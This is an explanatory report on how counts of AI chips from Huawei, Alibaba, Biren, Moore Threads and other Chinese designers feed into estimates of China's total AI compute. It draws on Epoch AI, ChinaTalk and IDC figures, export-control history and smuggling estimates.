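# AI chips from Alibaba, Biren and Moore Threads, and whether they change estimates of China's total AI compute

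## How AI chips are counted and who designs them in China

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. A large data centre holds many thousands of them. The biggest supplier is the American company Nvidia, which accounts for about half the AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Chinese companies long relied on Nvidia, but the United States began restricting Nvidia's sales to China in October 2022, and Chinese designers have since taken up part of the demand. Huawei is the largest of these designers, and at least nine others sell AI chips, including Alibaba, Biren and Moore Threads.

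Any estimate of China's total AI computing power depends on which Chinese chip designers it includes. Several analysts include Huawei and leave out most of the others because they think the others would barely change the total. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research organisation Epoch AI, covers Huawei but no other Chinese designer. If an analyst counts every chip Huawei has sold but none from Alibaba, Biren or Moore Threads, the size of the error depends on how many chips those three have sold, how much work each chip can do, and what else the total includes.

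### What a unit is

An accelerator does its arithmetic on a die, a piece of silicon cut from a round wafer. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the die hold the model's numbers and feed them to it. The speed of this transfer also limits performance, because the die does no useful work while it waits for data. The die and memory share a package, which goes onto a circuit board or card, and several cards go into a server. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), includes a photograph of an Nvidia H100 board with one large die in the middle and six memory stacks around it. Most versions of the H100 use five of the six stacks.

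Shipment counts normally treat one card or one packaged chip as one unit. Counting dies would give a different number for chips such as Huawei's Ascend 910C, which joins two dies in one package and so needs two good dies per accelerator. Some companies publish revenue but no unit figures, so analysts divide their chip revenue by an average selling price. Any error in that price makes the count wrong too. If sales are $1 billion, a price of $10,000 implies 100,000 chips, while a price of $20,000 implies 50,000.

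Most companies known for AI chips do not manufacture them. A designer such as Nvidia sends its plans to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all the leading AI chips. The main Chinese foundry is SMIC, which produces for both Huawei and Cambricon according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, while Huawei builds plants of its own. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) notes that Huawei relied on TSMC for dies, and on imported high-bandwidth memory (HBM), until the United States tightened its export controls. A list of designers is a poor guide to manufacturing capacity because two designers may be competing for the same wafers, so extra sales by one can mean fewer by the other.

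### From units to computing power

AI chips differ so much in power that a plain sum of units says little. The usual remedy is to express each chip as a fraction of an Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The result is a figure in H100-equivalents, or H100e, which Epoch AI calculates like this:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit operations per second)

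"8-bit" means that each number takes up eight binary digits. This format is coarse, but AI developers now use it widely because chips process coarse numbers faster. The peak must also be the "dense" one, for which the chip carries out every multiplication. Makers often advertise a higher "sparse" figure, for calculations in which the chip skips some of the zeros, and confusing the two can make a chip look twice as powerful as it is.

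A chip with a peak of 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second counts as about 0.26 H100 equivalents (H100e), because the H100 reaches about 1,979 trillion. A shipment of 100,000 of these chips counts as roughly 26,000 H100e.

US export rules rest on a related measure, total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the official formula; the Bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. It multiplies the number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, by two and then by the bit length of the numbers. Since the industry counts one multiply-and-add as two operations, this comes down to:

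TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length

The 512-trillion chip has a TPP of 512 × 8 = 4,096 and the H100 has a TPP of about 15,830, so the ratio is again 0.26. The strictest controls apply to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16. The threshold is only 1,600 for chips with a lot of processing power for their silicon area. Some analysts use TPP to compare chips with Nvidia's newer B300 instead. Their totals, in B300-equivalents, are much smaller because the B300 is much more powerful.

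For most chips, comparing 8-bit speed gives about the same result as comparing TPP, because halving the bit length roughly doubles the speed. The exception is a chip with no 8-bit mode, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts at its 16-bit speed. If such a chip performed 256 trillion 16-bit operations per second, it would have a TPP of 4,096, the same as the chip in the example, but would count as only 0.13 H100e.

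Because chips differ this much, ranking companies by units can give a different order from ranking them by computing power. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt by the newsletter ChinaTalk to count every chip in the country, estimates about 200,000 units for Baidu's chip company Kunlunxin, 170,000 for Cambricon and 160,000 for Hygon. In computing power, Cambricon leads with 44,030 H100e, followed by Hygon with 26,560 and Kunlunxin with 25,800. Kunlunxin falls from first to last, narrowly behind Hygon, because its chips average 0.13 H100e, compared with 0.26 for Cambricon's.

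ChinaTalk estimates that Alibaba has sold 470,000 chips, compared with 650,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C. It counts each Alibaba chip as 0.15 H100 equivalents (H100e) and each 910C as 0.77. By these estimates, Huawei's 910Cs supply seven times as much computing power as Alibaba's chips. Doubling the value for an Alibaba chip would halve that ratio, so an error in the chip's estimated performance matters as much as a proportional error in the number sold.

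H100e is also based on chips' specification sheets, so it can misstate how well they perform in practice. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, counts as only 0.15 H100e but has unusually fast memory. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at inference (running a finished model for users), where memory often limits speed. By contrast, immature software and slow links between chips make a chip perform well below its rating.

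### Stock, flow and rented chips

The stock of chips is everything held at a given date, and the flow is what buyers add in a year. The distinction matters more when sales are growing fast. Worldwide, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If sales had always grown at that rate, the latest year would account for 60 percent of all the computing power ever sold. China's growth rate may differ, but a designer that made up very little of the stock at the end of 2025 could still be a sizeable part of the flow in 2026.

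Cut-off dates matter for the same reason. ChinaTalk's counts for Moore Threads, Enflame and Iluvatar CoreX stop at about June 2025, so they leave out later sales. Sales counts also include chips that are not yet in use. Vendors book revenue when hardware reaches their immediate customer, often a server assembler, and Epoch AI estimates a further lag of weeks or months between delivery and operation.

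Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, much of it in South-East Asian data centres with recent Nvidia chips. Epoch AI assigns a rented chip to the cloud company that owns it, so its figure for China excludes these chips. ChinaTalk includes them, and they are the largest part of its total. Either choice is defensible, but leaving out a Chinese designer causes a larger percentage error in a count of chips that Chinese companies own than in a count of all the chips they can use. A gap of 100,000 H100e is 10 percent of a million but 4 percent of 2.5 million. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 may reduce the amount they rent. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

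### The Chinese designers

Huawei, the telecoms and phone company, sells its accelerators under the Ascend name, and the 910B and 910C made up most of its accelerator sales in 2024 and 2025. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, designs chips through a subsidiary called T-Head, which ChinaTalk ranks as the second-largest Chinese supplier. Baidu, the search company, has a chip company called Kunlunxin. Alibaba and Baidu both run large clouds and can be their own chip companies' largest customers, so chips used within either group may never appear as external sales.

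Biren and Moore Threads are younger companies that design GPUs, the kind of processor Nvidia makes. Shanghai-based Biren announced its BR100 in 2022. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the BR100 as allegedly the fastest chip on the market at its release. By ChinaTalk's count, however, Biren has sold only about 12,000 chips, the fewest of any designer included. Beijing-based Moore Threads makes graphics cards for games and workstations as well as AI accelerators, so counting all its cards would overstate its AI business.

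Cambricon, a Beijing company, specialises in AI processors. Hygon earns much of its money from general-purpose server processors but also sells accelerators. MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, both in Shanghai, design GPUs for data centres. Enflame, also in Shanghai, makes accelerators specifically for AI. Li (2026) reported in *China GPU race, Part 2* that Enflame planned to raise US$893 million on the STAR Market, the Shanghai stock exchange's board for technology companies.

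An analyst who counts only Huawei omits nine of these ten designers. Other analysts count a few more, so the "omitted designers" differ from one estimate to the next.

### The US export controls

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded certain limits on arithmetic speed and on the speed of the links between chips, including Nvidia's A100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept most of the arithmetic speed but had slower links. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 237,500 A800s and H800s combined over the following year.

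In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed link speed as a test, as the National Law Review explained, and brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. That month, the Bureau's *Entity List Additions* (2023) placed 13 companies, most of them branches of Biren and Moore Threads, on a list of foreign firms that cannot receive controlled American goods without a licence. The Bureau presumes it will refuse these licences. The restriction also covers certain foreign-made items that depend on US technology, and TSMC, the leading foundry, uses American equipment in its factories. Biren and Moore Threads therefore faced weaker foreign competition in China but had no ready access to TSMC.

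Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, and ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers took about 1.5 million of them. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge and expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 revenue in the following quarter (Nvidia, 2025). The same restriction covered AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips (Fortune, 2025). It probably helped the smaller Chinese designers more than earlier restrictions had. The H20 has about the same arithmetic power that ChinaTalk assigns to an Alibaba or Moore Threads chip, and it runs Nvidia's mature software, so buyers who could get it had little commercial reason to choose a Chinese chip of that class.

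Washington partly loosened the controls later in 2025, and late that year President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. This was a much larger concession, because the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January 2026. It replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited each product's shipments to China and Macau to half its US volume. Beijing then restricted imports of the H200, so Chinese designers' protection at home now comes partly from their own government. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia had stopped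 shipping the H200 to China by November.

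## Estimates of China's total AI compute and what they leave out

### A forecast for 2026

In early 2026, when Nvidia seemed likely to sell large numbers of H200s to China, one forecaster estimated that the country would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents of AI compute that year, with a 90 percent interval of 150,000 to 600,000. Legally imported H200s would supply about 60 percent of the total and Huawei's Chinese-made Ascend chips about 25 percent. The rest would be smuggled chips and Ascends that foreign foundries had made illegally for Huawei through intermediaries. The forecaster excluded rented chips because the estimate covered only acquired ones.

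The forecaster also left out Alibaba, Biren and Moore Threads, judging that they would not change the figures much. That is easy to defend for an estimate of the total. Huawei's quarter comes to 80,000 B300-equivalents. If the other Chinese designers together supplied half as much as Huawei, they would add 40,000 to a forecast whose interval is 450,000 wide. But they would then account for a third of all Chinese-made compute, so leaving them out would badly distort an estimate of domestic production. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory would probably hold back every Chinese designer in 2026, which gave the forecaster another reason to expect little from the smaller companies.

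The percentages are only a rough guide to the separate parts, and they do not match the median estimates for those parts. Some mismatch is normal in forecasts like this, because when the estimates for some parts are lopsided, the medians of the parts do not add up to the median of the whole. The smuggling estimate is lopsided because the amount cannot fall below zero but could be several times larger than expected, which pulls its average well above its median.

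The H200s, the largest part of the forecast, have mostly not arrived. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 of them were in storage in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had let in some H200s but had not approved large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained roughly 10,000. Sixty percent of the forecast is 192,000 B300-equivalents, which would take at least 480,000 H200s if one B300 does the work of 2.5 H100s (the ratio ChinaTalk cites for the slightly older B200) and an H200 counts the same as an H100. The Hong Kong stockpile is therefore about as large as the total flow of H200s that the forecaster expected.

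If those chips never reach China, the forecast falls to about 128,000 B300-equivalents, and Huawei's share rises from a quarter to more than 60 percent. Leaving out the other Chinese designers would then understate the total by a larger percentage, even if they sold no more chips.

### What Chinese companies own

Epoch AI estimates the stock of chips instead of the yearly flow. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's leading AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. Epoch AI puts the cumulative world total at about 20 million H100 equivalents, so Chinese companies owned a little over one million, compared with about five million for Google alone.

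The "China" category in these figures contains the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland companies bought through official channels. Huawei makes up most of it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei sold 180,000 H100e in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025 (90 percent interval 450,000 to 620,000). During 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper, because Nvidia's official exports had stopped. Which Chinese designers an analyst counts therefore matters more than it did when Nvidia supplied nearly everything.

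When Epoch AI published its sales database on 8 January 2026, it covered Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). You and colleagues list the same five. Epoch AI said it had chosen the largest designers, considering both volume and geographic diversity, and might add others as they grew or as more data became available. It has since added Cambricon, so the database now covers two Chinese designers. However, Epoch AI still mentions only Huawei of the two when it describes what belongs in the "China" ownership category in its answers to common questions.

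Cambricon was the next designer added to the database, although ChinaTalk estimates that Alibaba has sold more computing power. Cambricon is a listed company whose annual report gives the number of chips it sold, whereas T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, is one part of a much larger group. Epoch AI uses Cambricon's reported number as the starting point of its model. The database may therefore include the designers that are easiest to measure.

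Epoch AI judges that all the designers it does not cover worldwide "likely" account for less than 10 percent of the global stock. It bases this on industry estimates, the supply of high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS (TSMC's process for packaging advanced chips), and research into particular companies that it calls "relatively limited and shallow in most cases". It adds that it would have heard more about any other company that had reached the scale of AMD or Amazon's Trainium chips.

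These reasons support a claim about the world reasonably well but a claim about China only weakly. Ten percent of 20 million H100e is two million, which is more than everything Epoch AI lists as owned by Chinese companies, so the limit could hold even if the missing Chinese designers were as big as Huawei. The comparison with Trainium also sets a high bar. Amazon had about 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, equal to some 930,000 H100e, so a company could sell several hundred thousand chips of modest performance a year and stay far below that level. Data on TSMC's packaging lines would also miss any chip that a Chinese firm packages in China.

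The written review behind the judgement covers Meta, Microsoft, Intel, Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova, but no Chinese companies. Epoch AI says that any company missing from the list is probably less established and "may not have developed or sold any chips", which is hard to reconcile with Alibaba's chip sales.

The 10 percent figure may well still be right. ChinaTalk's estimate for all nine Chinese designers other than Huawei is about 1 percent of the world stock, and other errors in the world total are much larger. In January Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but Amazon's own disclosure then brought this down to 1.4 million. The difference is worth more than 700,000 H100e, over three times ChinaTalk's estimate for the nine companies. An estimate of the world's compute can reasonably leave out companies like Biren, but leaving them out of a total for China is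 a bigger problem because that total is a small fraction of the size.

### Adding smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) separately estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the remainder is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

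The report also gives enough figures to roughly reconstruct Epoch AI's total for China. The documented 300,000 H100e would equal about a quarter of the compute China had bought legally or made itself, so that compute comes to about 1.2 million H100e. Adding the median estimate for smuggling brings the total to nearly 1.9 million, of which smuggled chips are "roughly a third". Epoch AI's ownership chart now leaves out smuggled chips unless users switch on a separate category for them.

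In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where AI chips had ended up since 2022. The estimate, listed in its *Geopolitics of AI*, puts 72 percent of the compute in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. China's share is twice that in the April estimate, and smuggled chips help explain the difference. The April figure covers only ownership through official channels, and adding 660,000 smuggled H100e brings it to about 9 percent of 20 million. The two estimates are therefore compatible, although they cover different periods and the newer one measures location rather than ownership.

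More recent evidence points to more smuggling. In September Epoch AI reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. In the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China.

Converting gigawatts into H100e involves some guesswork. The Decoder reports that 15 million H100e need over 10 gigawatts, or about two-thirds of a kilowatt each. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would power around 2.2 million H100e. If the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling and other overheads, which roughly double a data centre's consumption, the number would be nearer 1.1 million. Either number is well above Epoch AI's median, though the 1.5-gigawatt figure covers most of another year. If Nanos and colleagues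 are right, China's total is larger than the published estimates suggest, and the smaller Chinese designers account for a smaller share of it.

### ChinaTalk's count of every chip

ChinaTalk's count, which includes rented chips, comes to 2.8 million H100e, with four parts:

| Source of compute | Estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nvidia and AMD chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
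| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The evidence is strongest for legal purchases, because analysts can estimate sales to China from the accounts that Nvidia and AMD publish. Nearly half of the legally purchased compute, about 224,000 H100e, comes from H20s, and another 116,000 H100e comes from H800s. For smuggling in 2024, ChinaTalk used an estimate of 140,000 chips from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. For 2025, it ran a simulation 200,000 times, drawing each uncertain input at random from a plausible range. The median result was 240,000 H100e until news of a single criminal case, a scheme to divert $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips, raised it to 312,000.

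Rented compute is the least certain part of the estimate. ChinaTalk listed known projects, mostly in South-East Asia, estimated a range for each, and then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered access. The biggest single uncertainty is Oracle and ByteDance's cluster in Johor, Malaysia.

The range for the total is probably too wide, because its ends are almost exactly the sums of the four lower ends and the four upper ends. The true total would be near one of those ends only if all four estimates were far too high or all four were far too low, which is unlikely unless the errors have a common cause. However, ChinaTalk says it could have missed some source of compute, and it claims to be confident only "within an order of magnitude".

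Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's count falls to about 1.8 million H100e, close to the 1.9 million derived from Epoch AI's figures. The match is partly a coincidence, because Epoch AI counts about 200,000 more H100e from smuggling, while ChinaTalk includes about 200,000 from Chinese designers that Epoch AI's China category leaves out.

#### The count for each designer

ChinaTalk's figures for Chinese designers are the most complete in public. The last two columns follow from its totals.

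| Designer | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip | Share of Chinese-made compute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Huawei, Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 498,971 | 0.77 | 55.2% |
| Huawei, Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 201,798 | 0.34 | 22.3% |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 | 7.8% |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,030 | 0.26 | 4.9% |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,560 | 0.17 | 2.9% |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 | 2.9% |
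| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 | 0.19 | 1.7% |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 53,000 | 9,600 | 0.18 | 1.1% |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,075 | 0.24 | 0.7% |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,750 | 0.15 | 0.4% |
| Biren | 12,000 | 2,304 | 0.19 | 0.3% |

The nine designers other than Huawei have sold almost as many chips as Huawei, 1.195 million against 1.25 million. But their chips are much weaker and provide only about 204,000 H100e, which is 23 percent of Chinese-made compute and 7 percent of the 2.8 million H100e total.

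Alibaba supplies more than a third of the 204,000 H100e. Biren and Moore Threads together supply 3 percent, or about 6,000 H100e, which is 0.2 percent of ChinaTalk's total for China. Even if each had sold ten times as many chips as ChinaTalk estimates, they would account for only about 2 percent of that total. On ChinaTalk's numbers, the usual reason for leaving designers out therefore clearly holds for these two, but less clearly for Alibaba.

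ChinaTalk's estimate leaves out two other companies, Tsingmicro and Sunrise, because ChinaTalk could not find specifications or order numbers for their chips. Each has shipped at least 10,000. ChinaTalk also did not subtract worn-out chips, and its Cambricon figure is higher than the roughly 135,000 chips that Epoch AI derives for 2024 and 2025 from Cambricon's annual report.

ChinaTalk took its Huawei figures from Epoch AI, so the agreement between the two is not evidence that either is right. Analysts' estimates differ, and Epoch AI mostly followed those from SemiAnalysis, whose work was the most detailed. For 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated 152,000 of Huawei's older 910B chips and 653,000 of its 910C chips, while the investment research firm Bernstein estimated 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000 Ascend chips of all kinds, but Epoch AI suspects this may include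 only chips that Huawei made without foreign parts.

The choice of product mix for Huawei matters because a 910C counts for more than twice as much as a 910B. At the ratings in the table, SemiAnalysis' mix comes to about 552,000 H100e and Bernstein's to about 386,000. The gap of 166,000 H100e, for one company in one year, is more than twice Alibaba's entire contribution. Settling Huawei's mix would therefore improve an estimate of China's total more than tracking down Moore Threads' sales.

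### Working back from demand

For a companion estimate based on demand, ChinaTalk added up the chips China needs for chatbots, business services, video generators, surveillance and other uses, and arrived at 237,000 H100e working around the clock. The largest item, at about 50,000, is business use of AI models, which ChinaTalk set at 40 percent of its estimate for the United States. It estimated that 300 million casual users, who occasionally ask for a translation or use a photo filter, need only about 1,000 H100e.

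Training needed a different approach, because a training cluster may run at full capacity for weeks and then sit idle. ChinaTalk started with the 2.788 million H800 hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 training run, and raised this by half on the assumption that Chinese labs understate their use. It then estimated how many such runs the country's labs carry out, and reached a total of 298 million H100e-hours a year. A chip used for training four months a year at 80 percent utilisation provides 2,336 hours. Dividing the annual total by this figure gives 128,000 H100e.

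The remaining steps are simple:

- 237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000, since inference chips that are in service work only about 55 percent of the time
- 431,000 + 128,000 ≈ 558,000, the smallest installed stock that could do the work
- 558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million, since only about 20 percent of all the chips China has bought are in operation at a given moment

The result matches the supply count almost exactly, and the two writers say they did not compare numbers until they had finished. But the last step divides by 20 percent, which multiplies everything before it by five, and that percentage comes from conversations and other people's proposals. ChinaTalk points out that the answer would be 5.6 million at 10 percent and 1.9 million at 30 percent. At 15 percent, a choice few readers would have objected to, it would be 3.7 million.

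The calculation also seems to count idle time twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20 percent as the share of all purchased chips that are doing anything at a given moment, so the calculation should divide the number of chips at work by 0.20. Instead it divides 558,000, which already includes idle chips because of the 55 percent figure and the allowance for the eight months when training clusters do not run. The chips at work come to 237,000 for inference and, averaged over the year, about 34,000 for training. Dividing their sum by 0.20 gives roughly 1.4 million H100e, half the published figure. The published calculation would be correct if 20 percent meant the share of purchased chips that belong to working clusters, but ChinaTalk does not describe it that way.

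The agreement between the two estimates is therefore weak evidence for the total. It makes a total of 30 million or 300,000 look unlikely, which is useful because people have disagreed so widely, but it does not make 2.8 million more likely than 1.5 million or 4 million.

An estimate based on chatbots and training runs cannot settle the question of the missing designers, Alibaba, Biren and Moore Threads, because it does not distinguish between different companies' chips. Its margin of error is also too large. Near the central estimate, changing the assumed utilisation by one percentage point moves the result by about 140,000 H100e, more than the 77,000 that the three companies together contribute to the supply count.

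### The official Chinese figure

A government total should in principle avoid the problem of choosing which chip designers to count, because data centres can report their capacity regardless of who made the chips. In a comment under ChinaTalk's article, a reader cites one such total from a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, according to which the country's AI compute reached 1,590,000 petaflops by the end of 2025.

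One petaflop is 1,000 trillion operations per second. Converting the official figure to H100e depends on the length of the numbers in those operations, which the comment does not give. The figure would be about 800,000 H100e if the numbers are 8-bit and 1.6 million if they are 16-bit, because an H100 processes 16-bit numbers half as fast.

The 16-bit reading fits the other evidence better. At 8 bits, the whole country would have less compute than ChinaTalk attributes to chips from Chinese designers alone, before counting any from Nvidia. At 16 bits, the total is slightly below the 1.8 or 1.9 million that ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimate for chips owned by Chinese companies, including smuggled ones. An official total would probably be somewhat lower, because some chips were still waiting to be installed and operators have obvious reasons not to declare smuggled hardware. This makes the 16-bit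 reading more plausible but doesn't prove it, since the officials may have used advertised "sparse" speeds or included machines that an AI analyst would not count.

Without a breakdown by designer, even a well-documented official total would leave each designer's contribution unknown. The total could be accurate even if every published estimate of Alibaba's share were wrong.

Later official numbers show rapid growth but have the same weakness. *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (闫, 2026), an article from the state news agency Xinhua, puts the computing capacity of the Inner Mongolia region at 363,000 petaflops in August 2026, nearly four times its level less than two years earlier. If all of it were AI compute, that would be about 180,000 H100e at 8 bits or 370,000 at 16. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that the industry ministry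 wants 9,800 exaflops (9.8 million petaflops) of "intelligent computing" nationwide by 2030. That is about six times the reported 2025 figure, provided that both use the same number format. Hart's article is a brief item on a small news site, and a target for 2030 is little evidence of what chips China has now.

Satellite images offer an independent check on individual sites. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is among China's largest AI data centres. They estimate that it has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI computing equipment and about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Satellite images can show buildings and land cleared for more, but not who designed the chips inside, so Cottier and Bye used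 Huawei's own documents for that.

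## Shipment counts from market research firms

International Data Corporation (IDC), an American market research company, counts the AI accelerators that each supplier ships to China. It sells its full reports to clients, so most of its figures reach the public through Reuters. *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026), a Reuters story in Khaleej Times, reports IDC's 2025 count of about 4 million cards. Nvidia shipped 2.2 million, AMD 160,000 and Chinese companies 1.65 million, including about 812,000 from Huawei. The other Chinese designers therefore shipped about 838,000, slightly more than Huawei.

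TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) relays unit figures for Nvidia and Huawei and percentages for four other companies, all for the first half of 2026. 东方财富网's *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial portal, adds a figure for Alibaba's T-Head and a range for Moore Threads. Except for Moore Threads, the ranges and the figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from rounded percentages.

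| Supplier | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Huawei | 812,000 | 572,000 |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 265,000 | 133,000 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 90,000–100,000 |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 116,000 | 70,000–90,000 |
| Hygon | about 82,500 | 50,000–70,000 |
| MetaX | about 66,000 | not listed |
| Iluvatar CoreX | about 49,500 | not listed |
| Moore Threads | not listed | 50,000–100,000 |
| Biren | not listed | not listed |
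| All Chinese designers | 1.65 million | over 1 million |
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 678,000 |
| All suppliers | about 4 million | 2.008 million |

Nine of the 11 Chinese designers that IDC tracks shipped more cards in early 2026 than a year earlier, but much of that growth had already happened by the end of 2025. *Chinese AI chips gain huge traction in market* (Ma, 2026) gives IDC's count for the first half of 2025 as just over 1.9 million cards, of which about 35 percent, or roughly 670,000, were Chinese. That leaves about 980,000 Chinese cards for the second half of 2025, close to the million or so shipped in early 2026.

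The designers' shipments have also grown at different rates. Huawei shipped 572,000 cards, 41 percent more than its 2025 half-year average. Cambricon grew faster, while T-Head shipped 133,000, almost exactly its 2025 half-year average. Alibaba remains the second-largest Chinese supplier, but on these figures its share of Chinese shipments is shrinking.

### Where Biren and Moore Threads fall

The seven designers named in IDC's 2025 figures shipped about 1.51 million cards in total. That leaves roughly 143,000 for everyone else, or between 120,000 and 170,000 allowing for rounding. This remainder includes Biren, Moore Threads and any other small designers IDC counted, so Biren and Moore Threads together shipped at most a tenth of the Chinese total.

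Moore Threads first appears in these counts in 2026. 东方财富网 lists it after Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon in a group that each shipped between 50,000 and 100,000 cards. If the list is in order of size, as the percentages for the first three suggest, Moore Threads shipped no more than Hygon, so between 50,000 and 70,000 cards. In six months, the company shipped at least twice the 25,000 chips that ChinaTalk counts for its whole history up to about June 2025. At ChinaTalk's rating for its chips, though, 70,000 cards would add only about 10,500 H100e.

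IDC has not published a figure for Biren in either period. Biren presumably shipped fewer than 50,000 cards in early 2026, since 东方财富网 does not group it with Moore Threads. Its managers told a Goldman Sachs conference in May that Chinese cloud companies were keen to test new domestic GPUs, which suggests Biren was still winning its first large customers. Biren's absence from Ma's list of nine Chinese designers with orders or shipments above 10,000 units is only weak evidence that it fell below that level, because the list also omits Hygon and MetaX, and IDC credits both with far more than 10,000.

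The press versions of IDC's data are also too imprecise to establish the position of a company as small as Moore Threads. Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) divides the first-half total into 991,000 GPUs and 1.016 million accelerators of other designs. Both that article and 虎嗅网's *大厂醒悟了，卷模型不如卖芯片* (2026) attribute 95 percent of the second group to Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon. That would be 965,000 cards, but the four companies' own figures add up to 895,000 at most. The 70,000-card gap is as large as the highest plausible figure for Moore Threads.

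### What counts as a card

Research firms usually build counts like these from interviews with chip designers, server makers, distributors and large buyers, and check the answers against company accounts and trade data. Firms in Taiwan, such as TrendForce and DIGITIMES, also have close contacts at the factories that make, package and assemble the hardware. These methods work better for chips that are sold openly than for the chips that Alibaba and Baidu use themselves.

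Sources use the word "card" loosely. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) gives Nvidia's 678,000 units with the Chinese counting word for individual chips, while 东方财富网 uses the one for boards. This makes no difference for most products, but Huawei's Atlas 300I Duo, an inference card, carries two processors, so 100,000 cards would be 200,000 chips.

Low-power inference cards like the Duo are the main reason unit counts can exaggerate a company's importance. They fit into ordinary servers and use cheaper memory than HBM, and companies buy them in bulk for routine work such as analysing video. The Duo's peak is 280 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.14 H100e, compared with 0.77 for an Ascend 910C. Five or six Duos therefore have about the same combined arithmetic speed as one 910C, but they count as five or six units instead of one.

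IDC's figure for Nvidia suggests that IDC's definition is broad. 凤凰网 notes that IDC does not break down Nvidia's 34 percent by product or say whether it includes the B200 and B300, which Nvidia cannot legally sell in China. The H200, which Nvidia can legally sell there, accounts for little of the total. According to 东方财富网, Nvidia executives said H200 sales in China brought in less than 1 percent of the company's data-centre revenue. ITBear's *国产AI加速器份额过半 推理与端侧成NPU增长引擎* (2026) puts that revenue at $89 billion for the second quarter of 2026. One percent of this would equal sales of about 36,000 chips at an assumed price of $25,000 each, or about 71,000 over two such quarters.

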